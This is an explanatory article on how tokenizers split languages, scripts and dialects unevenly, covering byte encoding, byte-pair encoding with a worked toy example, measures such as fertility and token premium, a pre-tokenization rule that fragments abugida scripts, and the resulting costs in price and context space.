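# Uneven tokenization of languages, names and dialects, and its effects on language models

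## What a tokenizer does and how its splitting is measured

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, predicts text one token at a time. A token can be anything from a single byte to a whole word. The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens from a fixed list, called the vocabulary. Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model and cannot easily replace it afterwards, because the model learns a separate set of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Camara (2026) argues in *Inherited Weights* that the choice also constrains later developers, because most models in use outside the United States and China descend from a few base models, and further training doesn't change the vocabulary.

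A tokenizer's vocabulary serves some languages far better than others. In *The Nordic token tax*, a study by the company Klang, Silfverström (2026) sent the same 3,000 sentences, in English and four Nordic languages, through twelve recent models. Depending on the model, the Swedish version took 32% to 68% more tokens than the English one, and the Finnish version took up to twice as many. Cutting a text, word or name into more tokens than comparable content receives is called fragmentation. It comes partly from how computers store letters and partly from how developers fill the vocabulary.

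### Bytes, characters and chunks

Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255. Nearly all text on the internet uses an encoding called UTF-8, which Ken Thompson and Rob Pike designed in 1992 so that existing files in ASCII, the older American standard, would stay valid. A basic Latin letter therefore takes one byte. A Cyrillic, Greek or Arabic letter takes two. Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Ethiopic (the script of Amharic, the working language of Ethiopia's federal government) and most Chinese characters take three, and emoji and rare characters take four. The word for "peace" shows the effect:

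| Language | Word | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | peace | 5 | 5 |
| Russian | мир | 3 | 6 |
| Amharic | ሰላም | 3 | 9 |
| Hindi | शांति | 5 | 15 |

The word takes fewer bytes in Amharic than in Hindi because most Ethiopic characters stand for a consonant and a vowel together, so fewer characters are needed. A text's length in bytes depends on both how many bytes each character takes and how much each character conveys.

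Most current tokenizers start from these bytes. This favors Latin script, because each of its basic letters is already a token, while a Devanagari letter starts as three tokens and becomes one only after the tokenizer has learned to join them. The tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had learned few such joins. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) ran seven tokenizers on two megabytes of text in each of 100 languages and found that GPT-2's tokens covered an average of 1.7 bytes of Hindi, just over half a letter. For Gemma 3, a 2025 Google model, the average was 9.3 bytes, or about three letters. A few experimental tokenizers replace UTF-8 with an encoding based on each character's script to reduce Latin's advantage. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) compared 54 tokenizers, three of which work this way.

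Before any joining begins, a step called pre-tokenization usually cuts the text into chunks, and no token may cross a chunk boundary. The rules typically cut at spaces and punctuation. They also determine details such as how many digits can stay together and whether an apostrophe can stay with the letter before it. The longest possible English token is then a word with its leading space. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a chunk can be a whole clause and a token may span several words. Small choices in these rules can have large effects on scripts the designers did not have in mind. For example, Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, classes Devanagari vowel signs as marks, not letters. A rule that keeps only letters together would break the Hindi word शांति at its vowel signs, and the tokenizer could not learn to rejoin the pieces, however much Hindi text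 it was trained on.

### How byte-pair encoding fills the vocabulary

The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data compression method that Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch brought to machine translation in 2016. BPE starts with a vocabulary of single symbols, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol. It then recounts the pairs using the new symbol, and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches its chosen size.

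A small example, worked by hand, shows what happens to a language that is rare in the sample. The sample holds 100 English words and 10 Dutch ones with the same meanings in the same proportions: *sun* 50 times, *day* 30 times and *milk* 20 times, against *zon* 5 times, *dag* 3 times and *melk* twice. Each word is its own chunk. The vocabulary has room for 21 entries. The first 14 are the different letters in the six words, which leaves room for seven merges. When two pairs are equally frequent, the one that comes first in the word is merged first.

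| Merge | Pair joined | Times it occurs | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s + u | 50 | su |
| 2 | su + n | 50 | sun |
| 3 | d + a | 33 | da |
| 4 | da + y | 30 | day |
| 5 | l + k | 22 | lk |
| 6 | m + i | 20 | mi |
| 7 | mi + lk | 20 | milk |

The list is now full, so the next merges are never made. The first would have been *z* + *o*, which occurs five times, followed by *zon*, *dag*, *me* and *melk*. The most common Dutch word has no entry, while the least common English word does, because there is ten times as much English text as Dutch. Dutch words can use two entries, *da* and *lk*, but only because English words contain the same letter pairs. Each English word is now one token, while *zon* takes three (*z*, *o*, *n*), *dag* two (*da*, *g*) and *melk* three (*m*, *e*, *lk*).

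To split new text, the tokenizer applies the seven merges in the order it learned them. The English word *sunday*, which was not in the sample, becomes the two tokens *sun* and *day*. Its Dutch equivalent, *zondag*, becomes the five tokens *z*, *o*, *n*, *da* and *g*.

Real vocabularies behave in much the same way. Silfverström gives an example from GPT-6.1. Its vocabulary of about 200,000 entries includes *meeting* but not the Swedish *mötet*, which the tokenizer splits into *mö* and *tet*.

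In the toy corpus, five more entries would have kept every Dutch word whole. Real vocabularies have grown, from 50,257 entries in GPT-2 to 262,145 in Gemma 3, but each entry adds to the size of the model, and the new entries still have to be divided among languages. Gubler found that how developers divide the entries matters as much as how many there are. Gemma 3 averaged 4.30 bytes per token across languages, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, with about 200,000 entries, averaged 4.25. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 164,000 entries and averaged only 3.19. Much of its vocabulary is devoted to Chinese. It used about 42,000 different tokens on the Chinese sample, compared with 6,500 for GPT-2.

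Two other methods are in wide use. WordPiece also builds its list by merging, but in the usual account it merges the pair with the highest ratio of joint to separate occurrences, count(ab) ÷ (count(a) × count(b)). In the toy corpus this would join *z* and *o* first, with a score of 5 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.2, because those letters occur nowhere else, while *s* and *u* score only 50 ÷ (50 × 50) = 0.02. UnigramLM instead starts with a very large list of candidate pieces, gives each a probability, and repeatedly deletes the pieces whose removal lowers the sample's probability least, until the list reaches the chosen size. It then splits new text in the way that has the highest total probability. In both UnigramLM and BPE, a language that fills more of the sample has more influence on what the list contains.

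### The measures, worked on one example

Researchers describe the result with a few ratios. As an example, the ten Dutch words of the toy corpus can serve as a short text, and the ten corresponding English words as its translation. Without spaces, each text has 32 letters and takes up 32 bytes. The English text takes 10 tokens, while the Dutch text takes 5 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 27.

| Measure | Formula | English | Dutch |
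|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility | tokens ÷ words | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.0 | 27 ÷ 10 = 2.7 |
| Share of words kept whole | words of exactly one token ÷ words | 100% | 0% |
| Token premium | tokens ÷ tokens in the English translation | 1.0 | 27 ÷ 10 = 2.7 |
| Byte premium | bytes ÷ bytes in the English translation | 1.0 | 32 ÷ 32 = 1.0 |

Fertility and token premium agree here only because the two texts have the same number of words, which is rarely true of real translations. Fertility is unreliable when languages express different amounts of meaning in a word. Swedish attaches its definite article to the end of the noun, so *mötet* means "the meeting". *Mötet* has a fertility of two and *meeting* has a fertility of one, but the full phrase *the meeting* also needs at least two tokens.

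Fertility has no obvious denominator for languages that do not put spaces between words. Thai uses spaces to separate phrases, so dividing by the number of strings between spaces gives a meaningless figure. Gubler counts words for alphabetic scripts, single characters for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese, and syllables for Tibetan, which marks them with a dot. On this basis, Gemma 3 has a fertility of 0.37 for Thai, meaning that a token covers almost three characters on average, and gpt-oss has a fertility of 1.3 for English. These figures cannot be compared because one counts tokens per character and the other tokens per word, so Gubler uses fertility only to compare tokenizers on the same language.

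The share of words kept whole has the same problem with word boundaries. It is also coarse, since a word split into two pieces counts the same as a word split into nine. It is most useful when the question is whether something is one token or several, as in research on personal names.

The token premium avoids the word altogether, since it compares whole texts with the same meaning. What it cannot do is say where a difference comes from. A token count is the number of bytes divided by the average bytes per token, so the premium splits into two factors:

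token premium = byte premium × (English bytes per token ÷ the language's bytes per token)

In the toy example the first factor is 1 and the second is 3.2 ÷ 1.19, or 2.7, so the vocabulary accounts for the whole gap. A language with a byte premium of 2 would have a token premium of 2 even if the tokenizer packed as many bytes into each token as it does for English. The byte premium in turn depends on how many bytes UTF-8 uses for each character and how many characters speakers need to make the same point. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language model tokenizers introduce unfairness between languages*, found that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, and that for some pairs of languages the lengths still differ more than fourfold when the units are characters or bytes. Models that read bytes directly therefore still treat languages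 unevenly, even though they have no learned vocabulary.

A language can have a premium even when it doesn't compete with others for space in a shared vocabulary. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes an experiment with about 7,000 tokenizers, each built for one of 97 languages. The premiums varied widely even when the amount of data, its content and the vocabulary size were held equal. Since no tokenizer was shared between languages, something about the languages or their writing systems must have contributed to the differences.

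A low premium can also be misleading. Some older tokenizers cannot fall back on bytes, so they replace any character or word they do not recognise with a single "unknown" token. A page of Amharic may then become a short sequence of tokens that preserves none of its content. Camara corrects for this and finds premiums for Amharic of up to 10 in older tokenizers and 6.8 in the newest commercial one tested. Because the premium is a ratio, it measures only inequality between languages, so a tokenizer that split every language equally badly would still score a perfect 1.

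### Bits per byte

All these measures describe the tokenizer alone. To find out how well a model handles a language, researchers need a score for its predictions, and the natural one is how improbable the model found each token that actually came next. Models with different tokenizers cut the text into different numbers of tokens, however, so an average per token means something different for each. Bits per byte solves this by adding up the improbability of the whole text and dividing by its length in bytes:

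bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token | the tokens before it) ÷ bytes

Fewer bits per byte means better prediction. Suppose a model needs on average 4 bits to predict each of the 10 English tokens above and 2 bits for each of the 27 Dutch ones. (Two bits correspond to a probability of one in four.) The total is 40 bits for the English text and 54 for the Dutch. Dividing each total by 32 bytes gives 1.25 bits per byte for English and 1.69 for Dutch, so Dutch is harder for the model to predict, even though it takes half as many bits per token.

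Bits per byte works well for comparing two models on the same text, but it can mislead across scripts, which use different numbers of bytes per character. Suppose two sentences have the same meaning and 40 characters each, but one script uses one byte per character and the other uses three. If a model needs 60 bits for either sentence, it scores 1.5 on the first and 0.5 on the second, so it appears to serve the second language three times as well when there is no difference. Meister and colleagues suggest that bits per sentence, measured on translations of the same sentences, is arguably fairer for such comparisons. They found that the language that depends most on the choice of tokenizer changed with the unit they used.

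There are many other measures. *TokCollate*, an evaluation tool by Variš, Stephen and Libovický (2026), includes average token length, the overlap between the tokens two languages use, and Rényi efficiency, which captures how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary. No single measure seems to be the right one to optimise. Meister and colleagues found that different measures are associated with better predictions in different languages. Nine measures combined, taken separately for each language, correctly identified the better of two unfamiliar tokenizers 89% of the time, before anyone had trained a model with either.

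### Why the tests use translations

Measuring a premium requires comparable texts. If the English sample came from news reports and the Amharic one from scripture, a difference in tokens could reflect the subject, the style or how much each text says. Researchers therefore use parallel text, the same sentences in every language. The most common source is FLORES-200 and its successor FLORES+, which Solatorio, Vicente and colleagues (2024) at the World Bank used to compare what speakers of different languages pay for OpenAI's models. Meister and colleagues used FLORES+ to test 31 languages their models had trained on and 183 they had not. Camara used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Similar results from such different texts are some evidence that a premium is not an accident of the sample.

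Parallel text has weaknesses of its own. The FLORES sentences were written in English, and translators often spell out what the original left implicit, which can make every translation longer than the English original. The prose is also edited and mostly encyclopedic or journalistic, and a tokenizer may split text messages, dialect spelling and sentences that mix two languages quite differently. Ordinary web text in each language is closer to what people write, but its content differs between languages, which is why Gubler, who used it, warns against comparing the results across languages.

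### Cause or symptom

Researchers disagree about how fragmentation affects a model's behaviour, and the toy corpus shows why the question is hard. Dutch lost its merges because it was ten times rarer than English. A model trained on the same corpus would also have ten times less Dutch to learn from, so if it handled Dutch badly, either fact could be the reason. Some researchers think the splitting itself does harm, because the model has to reassemble words from pieces that mean little on their own. They can cite *The Token Tax*, in which Lundin, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on exam-style questions in 16 African languages and found that higher fertility consistently went with lower accuracy. Others think scarce training data causes both the splitting and the errors. They can cite Meister and colleagues, who trained otherwise matching models with 54 different tokenizers and found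 that 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte lay between languages, leaving well under 1% for the tokenizer. Neither finding settles the question. Fertility would correlate with lower accuracy under either view, and languages differ in how many bytes their characters take as well as in how much training data they have. The tokenizer's effect was also more than noise, since changing it moved the score in all 31 languages by more than chance variation between training runs. If splitting causes the errors, a fairer vocabulary should make models better in the languages they now serve badly. If splitting is mostly a symptom of scarce data, the same vocabulary would make those languages cheaper to use but leave most of the errors in place.

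## How unevenly languages and scripts are split, and why

A text can take a third more tokens than its English version or several times as many, depending on the language and the tokenizer. In 2023, *Language model tokenizers introduce unfairness between languages* reported differences of up to 15 times. ChatGPT's tokenizer at the time used about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian and 3 times as many for Arabic. Large gaps remained even in tokenizers deliberately trained on many languages.

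The largest gaps are no smaller today. In September 2026 CLEAR, a research alliance on language equity in AI, published a survey of 200 languages in which one model used up to 17 times as many tokens for some languages as for others. According to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, clear gaps appeared even among the 20 languages most used online. The rise from 15 to 17 is weak evidence that the gaps have widened, because a maximum depends on the single worst pair of languages. Camara found that the gap had narrowed somewhat for Amharic. In the same comparison, Indigenous languages of South America, which use the Latin alphabet, had premiums of 1.6 to 2.7 on tokenizers built for a global market.

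### Gaps within Europe

European languages have much lower token premiums, but the gaps are still large enough to matter for cost. The premiums below come from Silfverström, who compared flagship models from nine developers in November 2026.

| Language | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.68 |
| Norwegian | 1.37 | 1.35 | 1.66 |
| Danish | 1.38 | 1.39 | 1.73 |
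| Finnish | 1.75 | 1.56 | 2.00 |

A tokenizer that does well on one language may do poorly on a neighboring one. Claude Opus 5.5's tokenizer had the lowest premium of the nine for Swedish but only the sixth lowest for Finnish.

*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) covers a wider range of languages, comparing six somewhat older tokenizers on the same texts in 25 languages. The figures are fertilities (average tokens per word), so comparisons within a row are the safest.

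| Language | Lowest of six tokenizers | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Spanish | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.61 |
| German | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.98 |
| Swedish | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| Polish | 1.88 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| Bulgarian | 1.86 | 2.33 | 2.84 |
| Ukrainian | 2.16 | 2.66 | 3.62 |
| Finnish | 2.61 | 2.99 | 3.41 |
| Greek | 2.29 | 3.09 | 5.73 |
| Maltese | 2.61 | 3.10 | 3.39 |

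The choice of tokenizer hardly matters for English, but on Greek the worst of the six, Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses 2.5 times as many tokens as the best. The other five average about 2.6 tokens per word on Greek, which would put it near Ukrainian instead of at the bottom with Maltese. The type of text matters less. Ovcharov found that the six tokenizers ranked in the same order on Ukrainian news and Wikipedia, although all needed more tokens per word for Wikipedia, with its many names and technical terms.

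### What larger vocabularies have improved

Tokenizer vocabularies have grown about fivefold since 2019, and nearly all the benefit has gone to languages other than English. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, measured tokens per word in Nepali, which is written in the Devanagari script. GPT-2's tokenizer used 10.97, GPT-4's used 6.98 and GPT-4o's used 2.32. For English, the figure fell only from 1.28 with GPT-2 to 1.23 with GPT-4o. Gubler found a similar pattern in bytes per token. Compared with GPT-2's tokenizer, modern ones fit up to 5.7 times as many bytes into each token for Khmer and 2.6 to 3.8 times as many for Russian, but less than 1.1 times as many for English.

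These gains depend on more than vocabulary size. Qwen2.5's tokenizer has about 152,000 entries, three times as many as GPT-2's and about 50% more than GPT-4's, but it still needs 6.57 tokens per Nepali word. Much of a larger vocabulary also goes to languages other than the one a given user writes in. On average, Gubler's two-megabyte samples used about 8,400 different tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary (16.8%) and about 13,900 from Gemma 3's (5.3%). So although Gemma 3's vocabulary is five times as large, the average language used only about 1.6 times as many different tokens.

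The improvement seems to have paused at OpenAI. Teaching material from the University of New Mexico lists GPT-5 with a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, the same one GPT-4o had in 2024. The programmer Simon Willison reported that William Liu then tested seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 and got identical token counts on all 31 sample texts. Measurements on GPT-4o's tokenizer, which many studies use because it is public, probably still describe OpenAI's recent models.

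### The text behind the vocabulary

The most familiar cause of the gaps is the mix of text from which developers build the vocabulary, so tokenizers of equal size can split the same word very differently. Meta's Llama 3.3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 both have vocabularies of about 128,000 entries. Llama splits the Ukrainian word *відповідальність* ("responsibility") into four tokens that roughly follow its meaningful parts, while DeepSeek splits it into eight, most of them one or two letters long. Across 12 Ukrainian legal terms, Ovcharov counted an average of 3.6 tokens on Llama, 5.4 on DeepSeek and 6.6 on Qwen3. He attributes the difference to DeepSeek and Qwen having built their vocabularies mainly from English and Chinese text, which is plausible but inferred from how the words split.

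Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, uses 41% more tokens for Swedish than for English, a slightly larger premium than the American models have. Silfverström found that its vocabulary has about 50% more entries with French letters such as é and ç than OpenAI's, but only about as many with å, ä or ö. Viking, an open model built for Nordic text in 2024, has almost ten times as many entries with the Nordic letters, and its Swedish premium is 5%. The Swedish translations are within 0.2% of the length of the English originals, so the other models' higher premiums cannot be due to Swedish being wordier.

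The effect of scarce training data is harder to isolate when languages differ in other ways too. Ovcharov found that Ukrainian takes 15% to 18% more tokens per word than related Slavic languages and suggests that tokenizers have seen too little Ukrainian. That range holds for Polish, Czech and Croatian, but the gap with Slovak is only 9%, and all four use the Latin alphabet. Bulgarian uses Cyrillic, as Ukrainian does, and takes fewer tokens per word, but it has lost most of the case endings that give Ukrainian nouns their many forms.

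### Bytes, and why no script is costly in itself

UTF-8 uses more bytes per character for some scripts than for others. This contributes to a language's byte premium, the number of bytes a text takes relative to the same content in English. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* lists three Asian languages with some of the highest byte premiums on record: 3.94 for Shan and 3.51 for Burmese, both spoken in Myanmar, and 3.64 for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. To encode the same content in as many tokens in Shan as in English, a tokenizer would need Shan tokens almost four times as long in bytes.

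Learned tokens can offset much of this disadvantage. GPT-4o's tokens average 7.8 bytes in Nepali and 5.0 in English. Nepali still takes more tokens per word because each Devanagari character takes three bytes, so the average token holds fewer than three characters.

Writing the same words in two scripts separates the effect of the script from that of the language. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) at the Indian company Gnani.AI made this comparison in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. They extended an NVIDIA model's 131,072-entry tokenizer by continuing its merges on text in eight Indian languages, adding 32,000 entries. Average fertility across the eight fell from 3.55 to 2.18. They then converted test sentences from the native scripts into Latin letters with ITRANS, a fixed transliteration scheme, and counted the tokens again.

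Tamil took 2.31 tokens per word in its own script and 5.96 in Latin letters, although the words were the same. Byte counts alone would have predicted the opposite, because a Tamil character takes three bytes and a Latin letter takes one. The other seven languages also took more tokens in Latin letters, from 1.59 times as many for Bengali to 1.94 times for Marathi. A script needs fewer tokens when more of its common sequences have their own entries in the vocabulary. The company had included some romanized text when it extended the vocabulary, but most of the new entries went to the native scripts.

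The exact ratios may differ for everyday messages. ITRANS is more regular than the spellings people improvise when typing Tamil on a Latin keyboard, and a tokenizer's training data may contain more of the improvised spellings. Fertility is still a fair measure for this comparison because both versions contain the same words.

### Relatives in the same script

A small language can benefit from tokens learned from a larger one. Asturian, a Romance language of northern Spain, has few speakers and is not among the languages of Common Crawl, the web archive from which developers take much of their text. Yet CLEAR found that it does comparatively well, because it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles better-covered Romance languages such as Italian. Similarly, the Dutch *dag* got its token *da* from English.

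Using the Latin alphabet does not guarantee that a language is split into few tokens. Maltese uses Latin letters, and its many words of Italian origin should help, yet it has the highest mean fertility in Ovcharov's comparison. Maltese is a Semitic language, and its closest large relative, Arabic, has a different script, so Arabic words in the vocabulary can't be used to spell related Maltese words.

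Camara tested the effect of a neighboring language's vocabulary more directly, with a tokenizer built from Portuguese. It gave lower premiums than every global tokenizer tested for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South. For Guarani and Quechua, the reduction was about 24%. Neither language is related to Portuguese, but both have borrowed many Spanish words, so some of the benefit could come from loanwords and some from similar spelling habits. Either way, changing the text used to build a tokenizer can help a language even if none of the added text is in that language.

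### Word structure

Finnish often expresses in one word what English expresses in several. For example, *talossani* means "in my house", from *talo* (house), *-ssa* (in) and *-ni* (my). A noun can take many combinations of such endings, so each form occurs less often than the English noun would, and fewer whole words are frequent enough to get their own entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Languages that build words this way tend to have the most tokens per word on Ovcharov's list. The Romance languages other than Romanian average 1.5 to 1.7 tokens per word, most Slavic languages 2.2 to 2.5, and Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and the Baltic languages 2.7 to 3.0.

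That ranking depends partly on the unit of measurement. On each of Ovcharov's six tokenizers, Finnish took more than twice as many tokens per word as English, but Silfverström's premiums for whole Finnish texts never exceeded 2.0. A Finnish text contains fewer words than its English equivalent, which partly offsets the higher number of tokens per word.

The Finnish translations were only 6% longer than the English originals in characters, but they still took 56% to 100% more tokens. Danish has about as many speakers as Finnish, but its token premium was lower on all nine flagship models, so the number of speakers can't explain the difference between them. Word structure may not be the only other explanation, because Danish shares much of its vocabulary with Swedish, Norwegian and German, while the only close relative of Finnish with a national standard is Estonian, which has even fewer speakers.

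### A rule that cuts words at their vowels

Some fragmentation has nothing to do with the text or the language. Regmi and colleagues found this while building a tokenizer for English and Nepali at Karela Technologies. Nepali words were taking about 4.4 tokens each. The usual diagnosis for such a language is too little data, so the team raised the share of Nepali in the training sample and retrained the tokenizer. They did this twice, and the figure stayed the same both times.

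The problem came from pre-tokenization, where many tokenizers use a rule inherited from GPT-2 that keeps unbroken runs of letters together and cuts the text wherever a run ends. Devanagari is an abugida, a script in which each consonant carries a built-in vowel and added signs change that vowel. Unicode classes these signs as marks rather than letters, so each one ends a run. The word *nepālī* ("Nepali") has six characters, the letters *na*, *pa* and *la* and the signs for *e*, *ā* and *ī*, and the rule splits it into six chunks of one character each.

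Since merges cannot cross chunk boundaries, for any text

number of tokens ≥ number of chunks

whatever the size of the vocabulary and however much Nepali it learned from. Counting chunks therefore gives a minimum fertility before anyone trains a tokenizer. For Nepali the minimum is 4.67 tokens per word under the GPT-2 rule, and 1.14 under a rule that keeps marks together with letters.

To confirm that a shortage of data was not the problem, Regmi and colleagues trained tokenizers with both rules on samples that were 5% to 95% Nepali. As the Nepali share rose, fertility fell from 4.84 to 4.76 (1.7%) with the letters-only rule and from 1.97 to 1.47 (25%) with the corrected rule. A developer who cannot see the rule could run the same test, because more data should ease a problem caused by too little of it.

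The team then trained pairs of tokenizers for five languages. The two in each pair differed only in this rule, and each language made up half of its sample.

| Language | Minimum under the letters-only rule | Measured, letters-only rule | Measured, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Bengali | 4.65 | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.67 | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 6.85 | 1.77 |
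| Malayalam | 7.34 | 7.48 | 2.11 |

With the letters-only rule, every tokenizer ended within 2.2% of its minimum, so the rule had already made almost all the splits. Correcting the rule slightly raised fertility for English, by 2.1% in the Nepali pair. Both versions of the rule treat English text the same way, but the corrected one allows whole Nepali words into the vocabulary, and because the vocabulary has a fixed size, they displace some English entries.

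The gains would be smaller in practice, since no general-purpose vocabulary is built from a sample that is half Nepali. DeepSeek V3 already has the corrected rule and still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to the small amount of Devanagari in its training text. The rule limits how few tokens a word can take, and the mix of training text determines how close a tokenizer gets to that limit.

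All 17 languages with abugida scripts in the study had the problem. The letters-only rule produced 1.47 times as many chunks as the corrected one for Tibetan and 9.02 times as many for Thai, but the choice of rule made no difference for Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese text. Arabic and Hebrew normally leave out their vowel marks, so the problem hardly appears in news text. Scripture, poetry and textbooks include the marks, and restoring them in a sample sentence increased the number of chunks more than sixfold. Amharic's high premium must have another cause, because Unicode gives each Ethiopic syllable its own character and classes it as a letter.

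Correcting the rule takes one small change, which OpenAI had already made by the time of GPT-4o. The large improvement for Nepali between GPT-4 and GPT-4o therefore does not come from the doubled vocabulary alone. The old rule is still common elsewhere. Regmi and colleagues examined popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found a letters-only rule in 63.3% of the text-generation models they could classify. Many of these models serve only languages that the rule does not affect, and many use a later version that lets a single mark attach to the letters after it. That version cuts *nepālī* into four chunks instead of six, which would explain why Llama 3 uses only 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, below the minimum for the original rule.

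Regmi and colleagues also tested whether the correction improves the model itself, not only its token counts. They trained small models of 268 million parameters that differed only in the tokenizer. After the same number of training tokens, the model with the corrected rule scored 0.390 bits per byte on unseen Nepali text, 4.4% better than the other model's 0.408 (lower is better). Because its tokens were larger, the first model had trained on about three times as much Nepali text, so the team trained another model with the old rule on that same text. It reached 0.393 but used 59% more computing power. Most of the benefit therefore came from fitting more text into the same number of tokens. The remaining gap of 0.65% could be chance, since each model was trained only once.

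### What remains when every language has its own tokenizer

The causes above overlap, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes when languages share a vocabulary. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* removes competition between languages by training a separate tokenizer for each one on 300 megabytes of text. Token premiums persisted with both BPE and UnigramLM, and giving languages with high byte premiums proportionally more training text made no measurable difference.

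The study then looked for traits that predict which languages need more tokens. At a vocabulary size of 65,536, three stood out:

| Trait | Share of the variation between languages it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the tokens in the training text and the test text | 23.9% |
| Average length of the tokens used on the test text | 16.8% |
| Proportion of spaces in the text | 15.7% |
| All three together | 29.7% |

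These are correlations, and further experiments changed how to interpret them. If a poor match between training and test text caused the gaps, training on translations of the same content should narrow them. The researchers tried this for seven languages with especially high token counts, including Khmer, Maltese and Japanese, and found no meaningful improvement. Token length nearly restates the result, since a text made of longer tokens contains fewer tokens.

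The test supported spaces as a cause of the inequality. Most tokenizers cut the text at every space, so the number of words sets a minimum for the number of tokens, much as vowel signs do under the letters-only rule. When the researchers let tokens run across spaces, token counts fell and the differences between languages shrank. Making every vocabulary larger by the same amount did not remove the inequality, but choosing a different size for each language reduced it substantially, apparently because some languages need more entries than others to reach the same token count. If so, equal shares of a common vocabulary would still leave those languages with premiums, even if developers had as much text in every language as they have in English. The three traits together account for less than a third of the variation, and the other traits the study tried, such as the number of distinct sounds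 in a language and the type of script, predicted less.

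## What extra tokens cost in money, time, context and energy

Text that takes more tokens costs more to process when companies charge per token for access to their models, as they usually do. It also takes longer to generate, because models write one token at a time, and it fills more of a model's context window (the most text the model can handle at once), which is measured in tokens. These effects follow from the token count alone, whatever causes a language's token premium and whether or not splitting makes models less accurate, which researchers dispute.

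A customer-support chatbot makes a simple example. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, assumed one that reads 800 tokens and writes 400 in each English conversation. On November 5, 2026, DeepSeek's Flash model cost $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written at peak hours, so an English conversation costs

(800 × $0.30 + 400 × $1.20) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00072

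The table compares this with the same conversation in a language with a premium of 4, close to Gujarati's 3.87 on DeepSeek's tokenizer.

| | English | Premium of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 800 | 3,200 |
| Tokens written, one step each | 400 | 1,600 |
| Price of 100,000 conversations | $72 | $288 |
| Conversations that fit in 128,000 tokens | 106 | 26 |

The bill is four times as high only if all the text is in the user's language. Developers often start each conversation with fixed instructions in English, which cost the same whatever language the user writes in. If those instructions took 2,000 tokens, the second bill would be 2.6 times the first.

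### What speakers pay

*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) was an early audit of commercial prices in 22 languages. ChatGPT's tokenizer at the time used up to five times as many tokens for languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, as for languages in Latin script. Summarizing news articles with ChatGPT cost up to four times as much for Telugu and Amharic as for English, even though the instructions were in English for every language.

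They then compared costs and results with socioeconomic data on each language's speakers. Speakers of the languages that cost more and got worse results were often less able to afford the service. These are averages, and the developers who buy access may be much richer than most speakers of their language. Still, per-token pricing doesn't offset lower incomes, and it often adds to the disadvantage.

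The cost of processing a language now depends heavily on the provider. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly bill for 100,000 support conversations, in thousands of rupees (1,000 rupees is about $10.60).

| Language | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek Flash | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.4 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Hindi | 14.9 | 19.1 | 4.7 |
| Gujarati | 16.9 | 26.3 | 5.4 |
| Odia | 47.3 | 37.9 | 5.1 |

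DeepSeek's model is cheaper than OpenAI's in English but more expensive in Hindi and Gujarati, so a developer working in those two languages who compares only prices per token could choose the more expensive model. The Indian company Sarvam's model costs less in Odia than either of the other two does in English. Switching providers can therefore save more than the extra tokens cost, if the cheaper model's answers are good enough, which the study did not test.

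The same problem affects comparisons among the large American companies. According to The CSR Journal's *Non-English Speakers Face Higher Costs When Using AI, New Study Reveals*, a Hindi translation of one essay took 1.37 times as many tokens as the English original on OpenAI's tokenizer and 3.24 times as many on Claude's.

Users can sometimes use fewer tokens by writing in a different script. Arimbur and colleagues found that typing Hindi in Latin letters cut the number of tokens by 32% on DeepSeek's tokenizer but increased it by 23% on Sarvam's.

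### Less room in the context window

At a premium of 4, a context window holds a quarter as much content. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) calculated this effect for a programming tutor in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*. They translated 120 pieces of help with Python errors into five languages and counted the tokens with three tokenizers. Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but 4.50 times as many with Qwen2.5's and 4.44 times as many with that of Mistral 7B, a 2023 model. GPT-4o's 128,000-token window can therefore hold about as much content in Bengali as 82,000 tokens can in English.

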